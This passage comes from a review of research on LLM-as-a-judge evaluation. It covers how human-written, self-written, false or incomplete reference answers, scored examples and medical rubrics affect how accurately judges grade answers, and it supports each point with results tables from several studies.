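Without a reference, the judges had little ability to identify correct answers to questions they could not answer themselves. A human reference raised their agreement on these questions to roughly the level they reached on the others. This is the clearest evidence that a reference can supply knowledge the judge lacks. It also means that a judge that can answer most questions can score well overall while grading the hardest ones poorly.

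The human reference also helped on questions that the judges could answer. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o's agreement on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.86 with the human reference and to 0.78 with its own. GPT-4o could already answer these questions correctly, so the improvement must come from having the answer in the prompt to compare against. Some of the improvement may come from more consistent verdicts, because the researchers counted a tie whenever the judge changed its choice after they swapped the order of the two answers. In single-answer grading, the judges' own references made little difference on these questions.

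On questions that the judges had answered wrongly, giving them references they had written themselves lowered pairwise agreement. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.28 to 0.14. The individual drops are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but agreement fell for all five judges.

Kappa depends on how many answers are correct, so it is harder to compare values between questions the judge got right and questions it got wrong than to compare values within a row. Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on 80 percent of answers. If half of the answers are correct, kappa is 0.60. If 90 percent are correct and the judge passes 90 percent, chance agreement is 82 percent and kappa falls to −0.11. GPT-4o with a human reference had a kappa of 0.59 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.67 on those it had not. This may be because questions that a judge answers correctly are probably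 easier for other models too.

A 2026 revision of the paper gives somewhat different values for the split in single-answer grading, but the pattern is the same. On questions the judges got wrong, average agreement rises from 0.12 without a reference to 0.66 with the human reference. The revision also repeats the test with prompts written from scratch, where the averages are 0.09 and 0.58.

#### A weaker judge with better references

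In single-answer grading, Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weaker judge with better references can outperform a stronger one without them, and the gap in single-answer grading is large enough to take seriously.

The pairwise results support a narrower claim, that a good reference makes the judge's ability less important but not irrelevant. Qwen with human references scored 0.56, above GPT-4o without a reference (0.47) but below GPT-4o with its own reference (0.64). When both judges had the same human references, GPT-4o also beat Qwen in both formats. Ability still matters because comparing a long solution with a reference takes some skill.

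#### How far the human labels can be trusted

The gain probably overstates how many additional real errors the judges caught, because the people who labelled the answers used the same human references as the judges. The labellers were told to grade as if the reference were correct, even if they found an error in it, and the judges' prompt said that the reference was always correct. A judge that followed a mistaken reference would therefore agree with the labels and appear accurate. Experts verified each new reference at least twice, which limits the problem.

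A further test suggests that the references helped because they were correct rather than because people had written them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared human-written references with GPT-4o answers that people had checked. Agreement was 0.69 with the human-written references and 0.61 with the checked answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Developers may therefore be able to save work by checking model-written references instead of writing new ones.

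The judges also tended to mark their own wrong answers correct more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or used one it had written, and human-written references reduced it. If a judge's reference contains the same mistake as its answer, the wrong answer will match the reference.

All five judges date from 2024. Newer models can answer many more questions of this difficulty, so a reference would supply missing knowledge less often on this test. The newer models could still have the same problem on questions that are hard for them.

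### References that the judge writes itself

Self-written references need no expert. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether they help, using 11 judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families. The judges graded answers by three other models on seven datasets, again with natural errors. One dataset consisted of 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set covering 14 subject areas.

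Their results appear to show that judges do much better on questions they can answer themselves. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 0.91 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.35 on the others, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.89 and 0.33. F1 combines the share of answers passed by the judge that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge passes.

An F1 score rises with the proportion of correct answers, even for a judge that detects nothing. If a judge passes everything and a share p of the answers is correct,

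F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Such a judge would score 0.89 where 80 percent of the answers are correct and 0.33 where only 20 percent are. Other models probably also do worse on the questions that a judge gets wrong, so a gap of this size could appear even if the judge graded both groups equally badly. Lin and colleagues likewise attribute much of the difference to the proportion of correct answers.

They therefore calculated a correlation that holds the correctness of the submitted answer fixed. Let G record whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether it graded the submission correctly, and A whether the submission was correct. The partial correlation between G and J is

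r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three. On MMLU-Pro, the result was between 0.13 and 0.29 for all 11 judges, so being able to answer a question was only weakly related to grading it correctly.

#### Why judges that know the answer still miss errors

The link is weak partly because judges often accept wrong answers to questions they can solve. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60 percent when grading wrong MMLU-Pro answers to questions they had answered correctly. GPT-4's mistake with the 295-dollar total is therefore an example of a problem that also occurs in later models and larger samples.

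The judges were also too lenient overall. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers each judge passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This gap equals missed errors minus false alarms, each as a share of all answers. Mistral Large 2 had the largest gap, so at least 22% of the answers it graded were wrong answers that it passed.

#### What the self-written reference changed

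Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. They also prompted it to solve the question again and compare its new result with both the reference and the submission. On MMLU-Pro, the partial correlation between answering and grading rose to between 0.41 and 0.59. Across the three datasets shown in detail, it rose by about 0.35 on average.

A higher correlation means that the judge's grading depends more on whether its own answer was right. The judge grades better on questions it can answer correctly but may grade worse on the others, so a self-written reference helps overall only if the judge is right often enough. On MMLU-Pro, using one worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging once the judge could answer more than about half of the questions itself. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

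This fits the pairwise results of Krumdick and colleagues, where a judge's own reference answer helped it on questions it had answered correctly and slightly hurt it on the rest. Both studies suggest that solving the problem separately can help a judge use knowledge it already has, but cannot make up for knowledge it lacks. When a judge uses its own reference, a developer can estimate how well it will grade by testing how well it answers similar questions. Lin and colleagues found that such tests were a poor guide when the judge graded without the reference.

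### Exact answers and solutions that need checking

If a question has a short, definite answer, a program can compare the response with the reference answer instead of a judge. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *LiveBench* because they think model judges fail on hard questions. The benchmark contains only questions with an objectively correct result, including recent competition mathematics, logic puzzles and programming tasks. The prompts typically include an instruction to mark the final answer so that the program can find it.

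A program that checks answers will not accept a wrong one because the solution is fluent, but it may reject a correct one in an unexpected format. A model judge with a reference answer is more flexible and can match "thirty-three dollars" to "$33.00". If either compares only the final result, it will miss a mistaken 8-dollar discount in a solution that still ends at 33.

The studies with human and self-written references differed in how they treated solutions that reach a correct answer through faulty steps. Lin and colleagues told their judges to consider only the final answer, so a faulty step could not count against a correct result. Krumdick and colleagues included the working in their references and told human labellers to mark an answer incorrect if its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference, even if the final result matched. A judge that ignored the steps would have disagreed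 with the labels on those answers.

A mathematical proof depends on its steps and often has no final number to compare. White and colleagues avoided having to grade written proofs by hiding equations in known solutions to olympiad problems and asking the model to put them back in the right order, which a program can check. This tests whether a model can follow a proof, but not whether it can write one. To grade a proof written by a model, a judge has to work out which steps correspond to the reference solution and whether the remaining steps are valid, so the reference saves much less work than it does on the shirt problem.

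## What happens when the reference is wrong, incomplete or one of many good answers

The gains in the previous section came from references that experts had written or corrected, mostly for questions with one right answer. References in ordinary use are often worse. They can be wrong, as some of GPT-4's references for MT-Bench were, or out of date, or they can leave out acceptable answers. For a task such as summarising an article, a reference is only one of many good answers.

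### Marking physics answers against a false solution

Suppose the reference for the shirt problem wrongly gave 35.20 dollars. A judge that only compared totals would reject the correct answer of 33 dollars and accept the one with the faulty discount. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested how far recent judges behave like this. Five models marked 1,151 answers to physics questions from UK school exams and university textbooks. Most of the questions were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, so the errors arose naturally. Three people also marked each answer, and their majority mark served as the standard.

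Each judge marked every answer under three conditions: with no reference solution, with the official solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by mechanically altering the official ones, for example by changing a number by a factor of ten, flipping a sign or swapping the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The prompts with official and false solutions were otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of the false content. Comparisons with the no-solution condition are harder to interpret, because only the prompts with a solution told the judge to be strict.

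The error in the table is the average gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers follows the human ordering, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Error: no solution | Error: correct | Error: false | Rank: no solution | Rank: correct | Rank: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
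| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |

Every judge's error was two to more than three times as large with a false solution as with none. The harm to correct answers is clearest in the 652 answers that people had given full marks, where any error means that the judge withheld credit. The judges withheld roughly 4 to 12 percent of the marks on these answers when given no solution or the correct one, and 29 to 60 percent when given the false one.

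The ranking of answers held up better than the marks. The judges still gave correct answers 40 to 71 percent of their marks on average, while wrong answers matched neither the physics nor the false solution, which is probably why better answers still tended to rank higher. If the judges had followed the false solution every time, almost every answer would have scored zero, leaving no ranking. A developer who only compares two models on the same questions might pick the right one despite bad references, but would get misleading pass rates for both.

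The set-up may have encouraged the judges to defer to the solution. They had to return a mark with no written reasoning, and their instructions were to compare answers strictly with the solution, although they were also allowed to give credit for a clearly correct alternative method.

### Judges that reject an answer matching the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) also gave judges false references, but found that many judges did not follow them. The researchers took questions from four factual datasets and wrote a true and a false answer to each. Thirteen judges graded both answers, first against the true reference and then against a false reference that matched the false answer. A verdict counted as correct if it agreed with the reference the judge was given, even when that reference was false.

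One question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The true reference is the tiger Shere Khan, and the false one is Bing Russell, an American actor. With the false reference in the prompt, the judge should accept an answer that names Bing Russell and reject one that names Shere Khan. This is a random swap, which takes a name or number of the same type from another question. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 instead wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers rather than volcanoes.

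When the true references in SciQ, a set of science questions, were randomly swapped for false ones, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to judges trusting what they already know over the reference. In one test, they used a judge's own wrong answer to a question as the false reference, and the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to have weaker beliefs. Plausible swaps reduced it too, with GPT-4o losing 22.0 points on SciQ instead of 48.7.

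The same explanation may account for the deference in the physics study. A model is likely to remember the villain of a famous book, but not the force on the bottom of a particular swimming pool. A number that is off by a factor of two also looks much less suspicious than the answer "Bing Russell".

#### Whether more capable judges follow the reference

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem, but their own results support this only for judges that answer without extended reasoning. These are the losses in accuracy on SciQ random swaps:

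| Judge | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 42.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 57.6 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3 4B, thinking version | 40.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B, thinking version | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 |

In the ordinary Qwen models, the larger version lost more, but in the thinking versions, which reason at length before answering, the larger one lost far less. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, lost less than 3 points on random swaps in the other three question sets. Results from two sizes of one thinking model and one version of GPT-5 are limited evidence for a general rule, but they contradict the claim that capacity makes no difference.

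When Lee and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, its loss on SciQ random swaps rose from 48.7 to 66.2 points. They read 50 random-swap cases in which the reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

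#### The same verdicts under two standards

Yeadon and colleagues count it as a mistake when a judge follows a false reference, while Lee and colleagues count it as a success. Either standard can be appropriate. A developer whose references contain facts newer than the judge's training data needs a judge that follows them. But if a reference is wrong, a judge that follows it repeats the mistake.

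Lee and colleagues' results can be rescored against the true answers. Every verdict that was right by the false reference becomes wrong, and every wrong one becomes right, so the new accuracy is 100 minus the old. These are the figures for SciQ random swaps with the false reference in the prompt:

| Judge | True answers rejected | False answers accepted | Accuracy by the reference | Accuracy by the facts |
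|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B, thinking version | 24.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 32.1% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% | 64.9% |

GPT-5 is the best judge in the table by one standard and the worst by the other. When a judge follows its reference more closely, more of the reference's mistakes end up in the grades.

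GPT-4o rejected 85.5 percent of the true answers, almost as many as GPT-5, so its 49.8 percent doesn't mean that it ignored the reference. It also rejected 86 percent of the false answers that matched the reference. GPT-4o apparently passed an answer only when the reference and its own knowledge both supported it. A wrong reference would therefore lower the score of a model that answers correctly about as much under GPT-4o as under GPT-5.

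The two judges differ on answers that contain the same mistake as the reference. Such answers should be rare when an expert made the mistake, but more common when the same model, or a closely related one, wrote both the reference and the answer.

Qwen-2.5 72B was the least likely to reject true answers, but relying less on the reference also led it to accept more false ones. With a correct reference in the prompt, it accepted 14.5 percent of the false answers, compared with 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.8 percent for GPT-5.

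Random swaps also understate how harmful a wrong reference usually is, because mistakes in real references tend to be believable. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o rejected 93.7 percent of the true answers and accepted 60.5 percent of the false ones.

### References that leave out correct answers

Even if every answer on a reference list is correct, a judge that relies on the list will penalise correct answers that it omits. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured this in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* by having people look up the facts instead of comparing answers with the references.

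While developing their method, the researchers collected 624 short answers to factual questions, each labeled using these fact checks. A judge that saw only the references and gave yes-or-no verdicts made 71 mistakes, rejecting 66 correct answers and accepting 5 wrong ones. Most of the wrong rejections involved incomplete references.

These counts do not give error rates, because the pool may have held many more correct answers than wrong ones. The researchers measured error rates in a later test, for which they drew 998 new answers from EVOUNA, a public collection of answers by five question-answering systems, and labelled 400 of them. On these, the yes-or-no judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rejected about 20 percent of the correct answers and accepted about 3 percent of the incorrect ones.

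EVOUNA's correctness labels also depend on the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of the sampled answers labeled wrong are correct, while about 4 percent of those labeled correct are wrong. An injected-error test that treated these labels as the truth would count many of a judge's correct decisions as mistakes.

For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the references list only Cleveland, which Columbus has since overtaken, and the judge gave "Columbus" a score of 0. For a question about where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, the reference is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the judge also gave "Melbourne" a 0. The prompt included instructions to accept true alternative answers and not to treat something as false merely because it was missing from the evidence, so such instructions do not reliably prevent the problem.

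So a match with the reference is much stronger evidence than a mismatch. Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, around this difference. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a serious factual error. Otherwise it consults a short note based on Wikipedia. A model writes the note after seeing only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence which evidence the model finds.

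With the same underlying model, FactForm reduced wrongful rejections on the fresh answers from 20 to 8 percent but raised wrongful acceptances from 3 to 7 percent. Its net discrimination was about 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the yes-or-no judge. Giving that judge the same note, with no other change, produced roughly half of the improvement.

Outside evidence can also introduce errors. The Beaufort scale number for a gale is 8, but FactForm accepted 9 after a loosely worded note said that gales span forces 8 and 9. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the judge with references alone was more accurate than FactForm. FactForm also lost its overall advantage when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek as the judge. On the less disputed answers that every grader scored, FactForm's average error was 0.071, compared with about 0.05 for judges with only the references, though the difference was within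 the margin of error. The extra evidence seems worthwhile mainly when the references are old or incomplete.

Even a correct and current solution can be too narrow. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues looked at answers to which all five judges gave the same mark and human markers gave the opposite one. Giving the judges the correct solution reduced the cases where they all gave full marks to a worthless answer from 13 to 2, but the cases where they all gave zero to a fully correct answer rose from 9 to 12. That increase could be chance, but the cases show how a correct answer can fail to match the reference. Some were estimates, such as the number of books a library can hold, and others involved rounding. For example, the judges rejected 9.361 yards where the official answer is 9.4.

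### One good summary among many

Two accurate summaries of the same article can have few facts in common, so no set of references could cover every acceptable summary. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), by staff of the company Hosho, tested how a reference affects a judge in this situation. It used 310 news summaries in which people had labelled each sentence as accurate or not. The errors were natural, and each article also came with a summary written by a person, which served as the reference.

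The researchers had the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, report the errors in each summary, and varied only the other material it saw. The rates below are sentence-level, and the detection rate for the reference alone is calculated from the other published figures.

| The judge also sees | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
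| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

With no source, the judge flagged most sentences, whether or not they were accurate. Giving it the article kept it from flagging accurate sentences, though it also caught slightly fewer inaccurate ones. The reference alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit and more than doubled the false-alarm rate.

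Kumar and colleagues explain the false alarms by noting that every summary includes some details and omits others. Suppose an article reports that a fire began in a kitchen and injured four people. The reference mentions the kitchen but not the injuries, while the summary under review mentions the injuries. A judge that checks against the reference reports the injuries as an unsupported claim, even though the article supports it. Measuring only detection would have hidden this harm, because detection was higher with the reference in the prompt than with the article alone.

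It is less clear why the judge relied on the reference when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article for the relevant passage, but they did not test this.

Two repeat runs gave nearly the same balanced accuracy for both conditions with a reference, but the finding comes from one judge and one collection of summaries. The researchers pooled three runs of the judge and counted any objection that appeared in at least one, which inflates every false-alarm rate in the table. A second model decided whether each objection pointed to a labelled error. Under a stricter method based on quoted text, the judge still scored slightly lower with the reference than with no source at all.

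The same judge was much more accurate with a reference when each question had one right answer. On 500 pairs of correct and false answers from HaluEval, a question-answering benchmark, its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a source nor a reference, 0.852 with only the background text that supports the answer, and 0.919 with only the reference. Adding the reference to the background text raised balanced accuracy by 0.05, whereas adding a reference to the news article had lowered balanced accuracy by 0.15.

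Part of the reference's lead over the background text arose because the correct answers repeated the reference, which gave the judge little reason to object to them. Kumar and colleagues consider the detection rate a fairer comparison. It was 0.88 with the reference and 0.85 with the background text, so the reference was at least as good for finding false answers.

### Why references can still help with open-ended answers

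Despite the news result, references can help when several answers are acceptable. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that references helped on five collections of open-ended tasks, which included general instructions, conversations and summaries written to meet specific requests. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 smaller open-weight models judged which of two answers people preferred.

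| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Their prompt, with reference | 79.1% |
| Earlier prompt from the LLMBar benchmark, no reference | 72.3% |
| LLMBar prompt, with reference | 74.0% |

The gain was much larger when the prompt included instructions for using the reference. The older LLMBar prompt mostly just gives the reference. In their prompt, Shi and colleagues tell the judge to treat the reference as an example of a successful answer, check facts against it and compare how closely each answer matches its quality. Another of their prompts, in which they only asked which answer was more similar to the reference, reached 77.7 percent.

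Several differences from the news test could explain the opposite results, but the most important is probably the form of the verdict. A judge that flags sentences one by one raises a false alarm whenever it objects to an accurate sentence that the reference doesn't cover. When a judge compares two answers, both are likely to contain material that the reference lacks. If the judge holds this against both, the objections partly cancel out and the choice depends on the remaining differences between them.

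Shi and colleagues even instruct the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. The judge still improved at pairwise comparison under that rule, but the rule would probably produce many false alarms if the judge had to flag individual sentences in a news summary.

The researchers also had judges score each answer separately from 1 to 5, then checked whether the preferred answer had the higher score. A reference raised the smaller judges' average accuracy from 67.8 to 73.6 percent. This does not contradict the explanation, because only the order of the two scores counted, so becoming equally harsh towards both answers would not have lowered a judge's accuracy.

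The standard of success also differed. People's preferences depend on whether an answer does what the user asked, and one good example can make that clear even if other good answers look different. A news summary contains an error when it conflicts with the article, and a reference that covers only part of the article may contain nothing relevant to that error.

How much a reference helped also depended on the judge's ability. Most of the 11 models were considerably weaker than GPT-4o, so the reference gave them a better answer than they could have written. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, its average rose only from 86.8 to 87.6 percent, and its score on the summaries fell from 81.0 to 80.7 percent.

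Stronger judges became slightly more accurate when their references were better. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o was right 85.4 percent of the time with no reference, 86.8 percent with references it wrote itself and 88.4 percent after people corrected some of them. GPT-4.1 improved by similar amounts.

When a reference is only one of many good answers, one remedy is to supply several. Shi and colleagues tried this on four of the collections. Running the judge separately with references from different models and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 78.2 to 78.9 percent. Putting three references into one prompt lowered it to 76.2 percent when the judge had to consider an answer's overall similarity to all three, and to 74.8 percent when it had to look for the best match. Those prompts also differed from the single-reference prompt in other ways, so the number of references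 may not be the only cause of the drop.

### References with a score attached

Where many answers are acceptable, developers sometimes show the judge an example answer together with the score it deserves. The judge can then be biased towards giving that score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on FLASK, a benchmark with 2,001 answers that people had scored from 1 to 5. FLASK's reference answers all deserve a 5, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer for each score from 1 to 4 and checking that it fitted the description of that score.

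Three of the five judges, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, tended to give scores close to the example's score when that score was between 1 and 4. An example marked 2 would pull the scores of both good and bad answers towards 2, which makes an injected error harder to detect from the score.

Reference answers with full marks did not have this effect and gave the best agreement with human scores. Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, but it gave lower scores when it had a reference marked 5. For the two Qwen judges, only references marked 4 or 5 improved agreement with human scores compared with having no reference.

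The printed score and the quality of the text changed together, so the design cannot show which one caused the drift. Attaching a false score to the same text would separate their effects. Either way, the results support using a full-mark reference rather than a single mediocre example.

Showing examples from the whole range of scores may not solve the problem. In another part of their study, Yeadon and colleagues had the same five models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. With only the marking guidance, the average of the five models' marks differed from the average human mark by 12.9 points out of 100. Adding five marked example scripts, ranging from weak to strong, reduced the difference to 3.2 points.

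The examples did not help the models tell better scripts from worse ones. The rank correlation with the human marks was −0.04 before the examples and 0.03 after, both indistinguishable from zero. The models had learned roughly where the marks should fall and now gave nearly every script a mark close to the average. The human marks were a poor standard for ranking, since the five markers hardly agreed on the order, with an average correlation of 0.05. But a developer who looked only at the size of the error would have concluded that the examples made the judge four times as accurate.

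## Why a rubric can miss errors outside its criteria

A rubric, like a reference answer, helps a judge only with what it covers, so an answer with a dangerous mistake can still score highly. Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens in medicine, where several benchmarks use rubrics to grade long answers that have no single correct form.

### How an error reaches the score

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI with rubrics written by physicians, uses a typical scoring rule. Each criterion k is worth wₖ points, from −10 to 10. Criteria with negative points describe things an answer should not contain. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion (mₖ = 1) or not (mₖ = 0), and the score is

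S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / P

where P is the sum of the positive points. If mₖ′ is the verdict on a faulty copy of the answer, the copy's score is lower by

S − S′ = [w₁(m₁ − m₁′) + … + wₙ(mₙ − mₙ′)] / P

A criterion that gets the same verdict on the original answer and the copy with an injected error adds nothing to the difference between their scores. The error therefore lowers the score only if a criterion covers the fact that was changed, the judge passes the original and fails the faulty copy on that criterion, and the change in verdict affects the total.

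Suppose a patient with an underactive thyroid asks how to start taking levothyroxine. The original answer gives a starting dose of 50 micrograms a day. The faulty copy is identical except that it gives 5,000 micrograms, a hundredfold overdose.

| Criterion | Points | Original | Faulty copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names levothyroxine as the standard treatment | 8 | Met | Met |
| Says to take it on an empty stomach | 6 | Met | Met |
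| Says to keep it apart from calcium and iron tablets | 5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a blood test after six to eight weeks | 8 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that the dose is too high | 7 | Met | Met |
| Asks about heart disease and pregnancy | 7 | Not met | Not met |
| Says that treatment is usually lifelong | 5 | Met | Met |
| Warns against stopping without medical advice | 5 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 4 | Met | Met |
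| Recommends iodine supplements instead | −8 | Not met | Not met |

Both answers score 48 / 55 = 0.87. The judge applied every criterion correctly, and the rubric looks thorough, but none of its criteria covers the dose.

An eleventh criterion, worth 8 points for a starting dose between 25 and 100 micrograms, would raise the original's score to 56 / 63 = 0.89 and lower the copy's to 48 / 63 = 0.76. This works only if the original meets the criterion and the judge notices that 5,000 is outside the range. If the criterion required both a suitable dose and an explanation of how to adjust it, an original without the explanation would already fail, so the overdose in the copy would not lower the score further.

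Even a changed verdict may not affect the final result. With a pass mark of 0.70, both answers still pass. A score already at the bottom of the scale cannot fall, and Farrow and colleagues excluded 64 questions from one benchmark because the original answers' scores could not drop. Changes on two criteria can also cancel out, though this happened in only about 1 percent of their pairs.

Severity cut-offs have a similar effect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests judges on omissions in clinical notes, a physician rechecked ten facts that an automatic rule had flagged as critical. The physician first agreed that one was critical, then six after a second look with more context, but considered all ten clinically material. Moving the cut-off would change which omissions the rule reports, even if the judge read the notes the same way.

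### Three rubrics for the same errors

Farrow and colleagues first varied the rubric while keeping the errors fixed. They used MedHallu, a public set of medical questions based on research papers, which pairs a correct answer to each question with a false one written by a model. In 510 of 1,000 pairs, the correct answer relied on details of its source study, while the false answer usually did not. A judge could have used that difference instead of checking the medical claims, so the researchers dropped those pairs and kept the other 490.

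Three judges scored every answer separately with three kinds of rubric. The generic rubric had the same 12 criteria for every question, including whether the answer was medically accurate, relevant and complete. A model called OpenRubrics wrote the question-level rubrics, with about eight criteria each. It received the question, but its instructions called for universal principles. The fact-level rubrics came from a system called RubricHub and averaged 29 criteria each. For a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes, a generic criterion might be that the answer is correct, while a fact-level one might be that it names an autoimmune attack on insulin-producing cells.

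The table gives paired AUROC for all 490 pairs and for the 195 hard ones, whose false answers had fooled the most models in an earlier test.

| Judge | Generic: all | Generic: hard | Question-level: all | Question-level: hard | Fact-level: all | Fact-level: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.397 | 0.626 | 0.513 | 0.785 | 0.736 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.582 | 0.817 | 0.767 |
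| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.641 | 0.669 | 0.580 | 0.826 | 0.792 |

Fact-level criteria helped the weaker judges most. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-14B by 0.21 with the generic rubric but by only 0.04 with fact-level rubrics. A judge needs much less medical knowledge to find a particular fact in an answer than to decide whether the answer is "medically accurate". On hard pairs, Qwen3-14B with the generic rubric gave the higher score to the false answer more often than to the correct one.

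Making a rubric more specific did not always help. GPT-4.1 did considerably worse with the question-level rubrics than with the generic one, and on easy and medium pairs the generic rubric was at least as good as the fact-level ones. The question-level criteria suited each question but often gave the judge no particular fact to check. A direct question about factual accuracy was more useful to a capable judge than these criteria.

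#### Removing the factual criteria

To find out which criteria mattered, the researchers had a model sort the 5,633 fact-level criteria for the hard pairs. It classed 79 percent as checkable in a reference book. When the researchers removed these criteria, GPT-4.1's paired AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6 to 39 percent.

Removing four-fifths of any rubric would probably create some ties, and the researchers did not try removing the same number of criteria at random. The verdicts on individual criteria are better evidence. When at least one of the two answers met a fact-checking criterion, the correct answer alone met it 69 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other criteria. But neither answer met 73 percent of the fact-checking criteria, so most of them could not help distinguish the two. Even a good answer leaves out many items on a long list of exact facts.

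MedHallu was also an unusually easy setting for fact-level rubrics. RubricHub had access to most of the research abstract behind each question, and the correct answer was that abstract's conclusion. A simple program that only estimated whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well on the hard pairs as judges with these rubrics. The fact-level criteria therefore worked much like a reference answer, and a rubric writer without the abstract would probably write less useful criteria.

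### Errors that the rubric writers did not foresee

In their main experiment, Farrow and colleagues injected 13 types of error into answers to questions from three existing benchmarks, then scored the answers with the benchmarks' own rubrics. Four types are false factual statements: a wrong dosage, a wrong threshold, a wrong treatment and fabricated evidence. Three concern the patient's condition: a missed contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment), a wrong diagnosis and an unsupported additional diagnosis. Two are recommending too little urgency (under-triage) and too much (over-triage). The other four are omitting a critical step, failing to ask for necessary information, overconfidence, and applying a finding to too broad a group.

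OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models had to agree that an error type could fit an answer before a third, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, inserted the error. This process did not use the rubric, so errors could occur wherever the answer allowed, including outside the rubric's criteria. An earlier medical test instead told a model to contradict the rubric, which guarantees that some criterion covers each error. A dosage edit could remove at most six tokens (words or parts of words) and add at most six.

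Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors, four medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80 percent of reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69 percent of pairs. Most disagreements concerned fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. In one pair, the error was an invented registry study added to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. An unchanged score is easier to defend for these disputed errors than for a wrong dosage or threshold, which every reviewer considered consequential.

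| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Faulty copy scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

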